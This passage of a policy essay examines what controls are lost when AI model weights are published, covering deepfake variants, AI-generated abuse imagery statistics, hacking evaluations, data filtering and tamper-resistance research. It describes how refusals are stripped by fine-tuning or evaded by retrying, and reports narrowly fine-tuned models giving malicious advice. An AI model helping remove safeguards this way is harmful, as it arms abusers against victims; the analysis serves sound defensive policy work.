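The events of January 2026 support part of this argument. Because one company ran Grok, regulators knew whom to contact, and their demands could affect every user. But regulators enforce national laws, and Ofcom notes that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. X said it would block some images by location, so a woman's protection could depend on where the person altering her photograph lives.

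Governments can also make bad demands. The same power that lets a government stop a chatbot from undressing people in images lets it stop the chatbot from discussing a massacre, and a closed model makes both orders easy to carry out. Outside control is therefore an improvement only if the outsiders are also accountable. At a minimum, they should publish their orders and let companies and users challenge them in court.

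## What stops working when the weights are public

A single order from a developer or a government can change how a closed model behaves for every user, because all users depend on the same servers. This stops working once the weights are public, because other people can then run copies on computers they control.

### The controls a developer loses

Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove, because they work only if the person running the model chooses to run them too, as some will. For example, a company that builds a homework app on an open-weight model can install a filter, and the children using the app can't remove it because they use the app as a hosted service. But the model's developer can't make the company install a filter or find out whether it has.

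Monitoring fails because the requests never reach the developer. If the hackers in the 2025 espionage case had used a downloaded model instead of Claude, the victims might still have found traces of the break-ins, but nobody could have seen the attacks being planned or closed the accounts behind them.

Without logs, a developer has little except download counts to estimate how much a model is used, and those counts are unreliable. An automated system may download the same file every night, while a whole company may share one download. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable when a model causes harm.

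The developer also can no longer check who gets the model or serve different people differently, because anyone can download the weights. If OpenAI had published the weights of the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, for example, anyone able to remove the refusals could have made something like the version it reserved for verified defenders.

A developer can publish a corrected model, but it can't force anyone to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that products built on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, so people who don't know one another may have to fix the same fault in many places. If the developer announced the fault, abusers would also learn which version to keep. But a laboratory in the middle of a two-year experiment may badly want a model that nobody can change without its consent, and open weights provide that.

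Labels on AI-generated content become unreliable. The provider of a closed image generator can add a hidden mark to every picture and, if it keeps copies, check suspicious pictures against them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that people can remove or forge such marks with fairly simple processing, whichever kind of model they use. But a user with a local copy of the model may be able to avoid adding the mark in the first place. The absence of a mark therefore proves very little about where a picture came from.

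Finally, the developer can't recall the model. Even if every hosting site deletes its copies, anyone who has saved one can upload it somewhere else.

### When users change the weights

A model's refusals are built into its weights, so they are the one common safeguard that reaches the user intact when a developer publishes the weights. Many people who download a model will never try to remove its refusals, because they don't know how or have no reason to. This lack of skill would be a substantial protection if each abuser had to remove the refusals alone.

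Once one person has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, using the altered model takes no more skill than using the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. For a developer assessing this risk, how soon the first capable person will publish a copy without refusals therefore matters more than how many people could make one, because the number who can download it may be thousands of times larger.

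People also share alterations without the complete model. For image generators, these are often small add-ons that change what the original model produces. They are cheap to make and quick to copy, and one user can collect dozens of them.

Safeguards can also weaken without anyone intending it. A model's refusals and its useful skills depend on the same weights, so training to improve the skills can weaken the refusals. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its letters to patients. Every example trains the model to do what the clinic asks. The new model may write better letters but also answer questions the original would have refused. The clinic probably won't notice, since its staff have no reason to ask such questions.

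Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. In an experiment described in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update, models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

A provider of hosted fine-tuning can test each customer's copy for such changes, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know that the clinic's copy exists. If the clinic publishes it, other people may build on it, relying on the original model's reputation.

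### Deepfakes of real people

The best measurements of how altered copies spread come from image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 public variants of image models, each made to depict a particular real person. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022.

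People downloaded each variant about 430 times on average. Making one took as little as 15 minutes on a consumer computer, so one person could equip hundreds of others with little work. The count leaves out files that people exchanged in private groups, and each file can produce any number of pictures.

Of the roughly 2,000 variants the team examined closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the women were world-famous, but others were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The team found no sign that any of them had consented. The variants were based on two families of open-weight models, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, and people made them at a faster rate after Flux came out in August 2024.

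The number of variants used to make sexual images is harder to establish, because the researchers decided on ethical grounds not to generate any pictures and relied instead on names, descriptions and tags such as "sexy" and "porn". Civitai banned explicit images of real people, so some uploaders probably avoided saying what their files were for. Others may have wanted only harmless images.

Civitai later decided to remove every model of an identifiable person, including all of those in the study, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. This came close to a recall because Civitai held most of the known files. But users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, one of the most widely used sites for sharing AI models, according to the news site 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual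 AI Models of Real People*.

Five thousand is about one-seventh of the number in the study, so the ban may have made most of the variants harder to find. But it couldn't affect the copies people already had from those 15 million downloads. If a woman's likeness was in one of the re-uploaded files, people could still get that file from another site.

### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, has tracked AI-generated material of this kind since 2023. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025, which is about 2.8 times as many per month.

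Videos increased even more suddenly. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counted 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw that year.

Children are also reporting more images of themselves that they believe someone has faked. A British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026 and 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. These figures include images edited without AI.

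None of these totals separates open-weight models from closed ones. They also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, as the foundation acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The foundation also notes there that many more downloadable video models became available in 2025. This is a likely cause of the jump in videos, but the link is unproven.

The evidence about open-weight models comes mostly from what analysts see on offenders' forums. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source models, meaning ones that people can download and adapt, "the tool of choice" for making child sexual abuse material. On one forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models. Some reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims or child actors, so offenders could make new images of a child whose abuse had ended years earlier. Casper and colleagues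 also describe modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making this material, but they rely partly on the foundation's earlier work, so this is not independent confirmation.

The same forums show that monitoring can deter people. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that members advised one another against using hosted models such as Grok, and that some forums banned people who did. They worried that a company would keep records and that someone could trace the activity to them. The logs deterred these offenders, at least, regardless of what the models would refuse, and they don't have that worry when they run a model on their own computer.

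Many other people were less cautious, and some used Grok's public account to make sexualised images of children. X could stop that account from making such images once it chose to, but all any company can do about the 202 models on the forum is help to find them.

### Hacking

Developers cannot observe how people use downloaded copies of a model, so the main evidence on hacking comes from capability tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June), with earlier closed models.

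AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, per attempt. A model that is good at single tasks can still do badly here, because it has to plan a long sequence and recover from its mistakes.

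AISI then looked for the closed model whose results were most similar and counted the months between the two releases:

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

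AISI estimates that the open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months overall. It had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag. V4-Pro couldn't match a seven-month-old model on the network attack, and that older model wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new.

Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused one of the narrow tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times, without having to alter the weights.

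A separate evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supports the shortest of these gaps. Using different tests, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was framed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, without stating a bad purpose, it never refused.

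Refusing only when someone admits to a crime may be a sensible rule for a model that security professionals use. On a hosted service, the provider can support this rule by checking who the customer is and what else they have asked for, but it can't do this for a downloaded model. CAISI tested only different prompts, and it notes that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards regardless of the results.

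### Kimi K3 and the hardest tasks

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was better at hacking. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5.

The gap was widest on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in the test of browser flaws. It completed a network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

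One success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, someone who repeated the attack 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If they ran the model on their own computer, no provider could stop them by closing their account. A real company might notice the failed attempts, though, and the simulation had no defenders or alarms.

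The assessment was also preliminary. The institutes tested Kimi K3 through a hosted service before its weights were public, and the setup limited which tests they could run. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights, so others can now try to improve the model's hacking skills by training it further.

### How much time a closed model buys

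These results show that restricting a model because of a dangerous ability protects the public only until someone publishes the weights of a model with a comparable ability. After that, the developer's filters and identity checks still keep its own service from helping criminals, but criminals can use the open-weight model instead.

AISI calls this interval a "preparation time" for defenders, but it helps only if they use it. A six-month delay could greatly help a company that installs updates within days but would do little for a hospital that updates its software once a year. In Project Glasswing, repairs fell far behind the discovery of flaws. A developer that keeps a model closed to give defenders time should therefore also monitor how fast they are working, and perhaps fund some of the work.

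The delay may be shorter in practice than the gap in ability suggests, because the institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards to compare them with Kimi K3, and most customers can't do that. For some purposes, an attacker may already get more help from a weaker open-weight model that complies than from a stronger American one that refuses.

The delay could also be longer. AISI's estimate rests on two open-weight models, and both matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3's low scores don't show whether the delay has grown, because it came out only about three months after Mythos Preview and would have been behind even if the gap had stayed at four months.

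The method has other limits. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. When a model got stuck in the network attack, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. AISI also measured the gap between release dates, which leaves out any time a company spends using a model privately before releasing it.

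A gap in hacking ability is also weak evidence of the gap in other subjects. Bengio and colleagues report that the best open-weight models were about a year behind closed models in late 2025 on an index that combines 39 general tests. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Neither figure shows how long a restriction would delay help with biological weapons, for example, and a developer would need separate tests to estimate that.

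Closed access no longer delays the making of sexual images of real people. X removed an unusually easy and public way to make them when it stopped Grok's account from undressing people in photographs, but the variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux that people had already downloaded kept working.

### What still restrains users

Running the largest language models takes expensive equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes per weight, it would need 5.6 terabytes of memory. Storing each weight in half a byte usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, and Kimi K3 would still need 1.4 terabytes, far more than any ordinary computer has.

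Most people would therefore have to rent the equipment, as CAISI did when it tested GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors, or send their requests to a company that runs the model for them. In both cases a business has the customer's payment details, and a company that runs the model can also log and filter requests. An abuser who can't afford to run the model privately may lose much of the secrecy that open weights offer.

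Price is a weaker restraint. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised rates, one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed. At similar prices, though, a criminal could afford hundreds of attempts with V4-Pro.

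Skill probably matters more for hacking than for making images. Both evaluations of the network attack started the attacker inside the network, and the designers made sure there was a route to the end. Someone attacking a real company has to find a way in and avoid detection, and no such route may exist. They then have to sell the stolen data or collect a ransom without getting caught. A model can help with parts of this, but a person with no experience could easily fail at another part.

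Few of these restraints apply to image generators. The models are small enough to run on a home computer, other people have already made the variants, and the user can see at once whether a picture turned out as intended. Developers who want to prevent this kind of abuse have to do most of the work before they publish the weights, by making harmful abilities hard to restore or by keeping the model from learning them.

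## Building safeguards into the weights before release

Before publishing a model, a developer can train it to refuse certain requests or keep it from learning how to fulfil them. A model that refuses to discuss biological weapons may still have been trained on hundreds of relevant papers, and anyone who removes the refusals gets that knowledge at once. If the developer keeps those papers out of the training data, the model can provide little of that knowledge until someone adds it.

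A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mostly turns them into a form people can use. Once a model has an ability, removing it is extremely hard. Someone who wants to undo refusals may need only a few examples, because the knowledge is still in the model. If the knowledge is missing, they have to find suitable material and train the model on it for longer.

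### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of this idea. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one model on the whole collection of text and the others on versions without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

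The filter had two stages. In the first, the team used another language model to extract specialised terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and searched the whole collection for them. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went directly into the training data. In the second, a small classifier trained on examples of dangerous and harmless text classified the rest. Because the classifier processed so little of the collection, it used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors.

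In practice the team was more cautious than this design required. For the main part of training, it discarded every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the total, including many harmless ones. It used the classifier only in the final stage of training, and only for some models.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was enough to score 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

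The team next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the specialised text, in about 10,000 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.) The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the best of the added safeguards. A clinic that fine-tunes a filtered model on its letters to patients is therefore unlikely to accidentally make the model dangerous in this respect.

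The safeguard failed when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. This is a serious gap because many models can now search the web. The team points out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. That eases the concern about single facts, but a model might still help a novice choose among hundreds of papers and combine them. Casper and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested how much worse a large model searches when it hasn't been trained on the subject.

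Circuit breaking, one of the added safeguards, did better on these open-book questions. It trains the model to scramble its internal processing of text on a forbidden subject while leaving other subjects alone. Combining it with filtering made the models harder to attack in several ways, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users, such as vetted virologists. Anyone who stole the weights would not get the dangerous knowledge with them.

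The team also tried teaching the models false information by rewriting the specialised documents with errors. This added no clear protection and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, was less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company used a filter built for an earlier model to remove hazardous biology from the pretraining data, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had received the biology data in full. After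 both models were trained further to stop them from refusing requests, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

The most likely explanation is that halving the material on a subject has a very different effect from removing it. A student who reads half the biology textbooks in a library can still learn most of the subject, because the books repeat one another. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their word search could find, and accepted that this would remove harmless documents too.

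The tests also differed. In some of OpenAI's, the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which takes reasoning and general biology as well as particular facts. OpenAI presumably wanted to keep the reasoning and general biology in a model released for general use. Gpt-oss was also far more capable than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so it may have been better at inferring what was missing from its training data. Outsiders can't easily separate these explanations, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

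Even a strict filter can miss useful passages inside documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French despite being trained on English documents, apparently from occasional French phrases in them. They therefore filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

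Filtering tokens left the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, only as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents instead had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The model trained on filtered tokens scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable harm to its results in other subjects. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of models much larger than these.

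### How long ignorance lasts

Two papers from late 2026 make filtering look less secure than *Deep Ignorance* did. The first, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models. The same model can be represented by many different sets of weights that give identical answers but respond differently to fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the models' weights in this way, using very few resources, and then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on questions from the biology test.

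| Model | Score on the questions used in fine-tuning | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model learned the practice questions as well as the unfiltered one. The last row is just as worrying, because after the change a model trained on all the data looked about as resistant as one trained on filtered data. A developer could get impressive test results this way without removing any knowledge, and an attacker could presumably reverse the change.

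Rosati and colleagues conclude that, after accounting for this effect, filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. Their figures don't quite support so strong a conclusion. The rewritten filtered model was still six points behind on new questions, which test knowledge better than practised ones, though scores varied by about five points between runs. Rosati and colleagues also stopped after 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues continued to about 10,000.

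Rosati and colleagues' mathematical argument is harder to answer. They define a model's recovery time as the smallest number of fine-tuning steps that brings its error on the harmful task down to a chosen level. They then construct a model whose weights contain no information about the task but which recovers in a single step. Showing that the weights contain no such information therefore can't guarantee a longer recovery time. Two people who speak no Italian can likewise learn it at different speeds, especially if one of them speaks Spanish. A developer has to measure how fast a filtered model learns rather than infer it from what was removed.

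In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical documents the filter had removed. They then fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives results for their largest model, which had about one billion weights.

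| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

The twentyfold improvement came with little loss of performance on other subjects, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 15 novels, and only 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. Glarou and Jaggi describe these amounts as small.

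Filtering alone lasted only 0.10 million tokens here, compared with about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests, since a model may predict the wording of medical papers fairly well long before it can answer specialised questions. The models here were also smaller, and the subject was different. Until someone runs both tests on the same large model, a developer shouldn't rely on either figure for its own model.

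### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers have to filter data before pretraining, and repeating a large training run is extremely expensive, so many researchers have looked for ways to add safeguards to a model that already has a dangerous ability. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the ability. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive later fine-tuning, for example by simulating attacks and rewarding the model for withstanding them.

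Results have been poor so far. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers test the methods, the best ones last only several hundred steps. One step usually uses several examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it sounds. But outsiders have repeatedly broken methods that their inventors considered durable. An inventor may test only a few kinds of attack with fixed settings, while an attacker can keep changing the settings until something works.

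The *Deep Ignorance* attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. Assuming each costs $3 an hour to rent, that is about $100, or one cent a step. At the same rate, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes and cost $5. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can manage 100 steps already has the equipment and knowledge to run thousands more. Even a hundredfold improvement in resistance might therefore not deter an attacker.

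Good training material could cost much more than computing. The biology test and its accompanying documents reportedly cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to obtain than this fairly harmless stand-in. This expense protects a filtered model better than one trained only to refuse, because removing refusals doesn't require teaching the model any biology.

Larger models also cost more to alter. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups can fine-tune models of that kind. But one such group can share its altered copy with everyone else.

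*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison that year, found no defence that withstood every attack. It tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

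One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 but cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18%. Two other defences reduced some models' scores on that test to less than 10%, and tampering still made those models answer harmful requests. Greater size did not protect models either. In a smaller experiment with 64 training examples, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for one with eight billion.

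Some defences did help against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, one defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that fine-tunes a model on a large collection of customer messages without noticing that a few are abusive, but it would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguards.

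*TamperBench* tested only safeguards based on refusal, so it doesn't establish how well filtering works. In 2025, before Rosati and colleagues published their results, the UK AI Security Institute rated filtering as one of the two most important measures for managing open-weight models. It also said that dozens of training examples could undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes. Filtering still looks like the better use of effort, but its advantage seems smaller than it did before those results.

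### Testing the worst case

The institute's other top priority was an audit with full access to the model, including an attempt to make it as dangerous as possible. A test of the published version can be badly misleading. On an OpenAI test with long questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored above 20%, the estimated level of human experts. Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer needs to know the second result before release.

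Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first imagined the kind of attacker they were worried about, one with technical expertise, good training software, a collection of specialised data and at least $1 million for computing, but unable to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The team then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

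For biology, the team gave the model web access and trained it on specialised questions and on laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes. The altered model improved substantially on several tests but remained below human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, whose weights were already public.

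Training on 264 hacking exercises helped much less. The model already answered hacking questions without refusing, and its main problems were general, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. It failed every exercise in simulated networks unless it had hints. The team estimated that it would need 367 tries to solve three-quarters of the hardest individual exercises.

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model fell short of "High" in biology and hacking. The comparison with open-weight models addressed marginal risk, the harm a release adds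 to what is already possible. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss might add a little risk in biology, but they had not retrained the other open-weight models in the same way, so they may have underestimated what those models could already do.

The team acknowledged other weaknesses in its tests. It used fairly little training data and simple software for running the model, and it never tried to restore the biology documents that the filter had removed. Any test of this kind shows only what the testers could get out of the model, and someone else may get more.

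METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including at least part of each of the six that METR considered most urgent. The review led to improvements, such as the training on faulty laboratory procedures that OpenAI added after METR asked for data closer to one of the key tests.

But OpenAI set the limits of the review. It considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights, and made METR's report subject to its approval. When METR asked what results would have put the model in the "High" category, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds.

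The choice of attacker needs the same scrutiny. A government could spend far more than OpenAI assumed. METR mentions another case outside the test, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for good reasons and publishes the result, which others then misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a conveniently weak attacker after seeing the results.

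Few developers report testing their models against tampering. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with results from tampering tests. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done this work without publishing it.

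Results also go out of date as other models improve. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not get through a simulated network without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a long simulated attack on a network. The tests differed, but a developer planning a release now would have to repeat the comparison.

### Which rules can be built in

Filtering training data is well suited to keeping specialised knowledge out of a model. Instructions for making a biological weapon depend on precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for them but has had mixed results for offensive language. A model can insult someone without special knowledge, using ordinary words that no filter can remove.

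Removing offensive text from training data can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that filtered out toxic or harmful text and then trained their models to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data, possibly because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it. Filtering out specialised knowledge doesn't seem to cause the same problem, since Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training for a subject like biological weapons.

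Filtering the training data is also a poor way to remove bias. Bias can come from the way millions of ordinary documents describe men and women, for instance, and few of those documents would look objectionable on their own.

Rules about consent are even harder to build in, because the weights contain no record of who has agreed to what. The same picture of a woman in a bikini may be a holiday advertisement or harassment. The developer of an image generator can leave sexual images out of the training data, which should at least make abuse more difficult. But users have already made tens of thousands of variants that add a particular person's likeness to a published model, and they could also add material the developer left out. Casper and colleagues found that, among the image and video generators researchers have linked to deepfakes, only FLUX and Wan had documentation that mentioned selecting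 data for safety.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. Some of it is specialised, but much of it depends on ordinary programming, and defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Even where filtering works, it also restricts legitimate users. A closed model can answer a vetted expert's questions about dangerous biology and refuse a stranger's, but a published model trained without that material can't help either of them, unless the expert can afford to train it further.

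Many everyday rules, such as a ban on fake reviews, can't be built into a model by filtering. A model that can write an honest restaurant review can also write fake ones in bulk, and the only way to remove that ability would be to make the model bad at writing.

### Partial release and marks in the weights

A developer can also publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody can run the whole model without connecting to them. This would preserve some control, but the user's computer and the server must exchange data for every new token, which makes the model slower. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily reconstruct a missing part if it is small, and that nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold. Encrypting a model so that it runs only with the developer's help is possible in principle, but current methods handle only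 tens of millions of weights. These arrangements are probably most useful as a trial period before full publication, while the developer can still change its mind.

Other techniques help people trace a model after publication. A developer can hide a mark in the weights, or train the model to give a distinctive response to a secret prompt. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other. If an altered model turns up on a forum for abusers, any of these methods might show which original it came from. They could also help a developer find products that have inherited a fault from its model.

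Fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another can make the marks undetectable. Comparing models is hard to do at scale, because mapping how every model on a site like Hugging Face is related to the others would take millions of comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute likens these methods to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, because people can avoid leaving fingerprints but many don't. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt these methods.

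## Using the controls held by hosts, licensors and governments

Most people who use an open-weight model depend on some business other than its developer. They download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, pay a company to run them, or use an app that someone else built on the model. Any of these businesses can refuse to serve someone who misuses the model, and courts and governments can sometimes require them to. But each controls only its own service, and someone with a private copy and the right hardware may not need any of them.

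| Who can act | What they can see | What they can stop | What they can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that distribute models | Uploads, download counts, some accounts | New downloads from their own site | A listing, but not the copies people have saved |
| Companies that run models for others | Customers, payments and, if they log them, requests | Use through their own service | A customer's access |
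| Product builders | What people do in their own product | Forbidden uses of that product | Accounts, and the choice of model |
| Payment firms | Which businesses take money, but rarely what for | Card payments to a whole business | Little, beyond refunding a payment |
| Courts | The evidence that the parties bring | Acts by people they can identify and reach | Some of the harm, through damages |

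### Sites, hosts and payment firms

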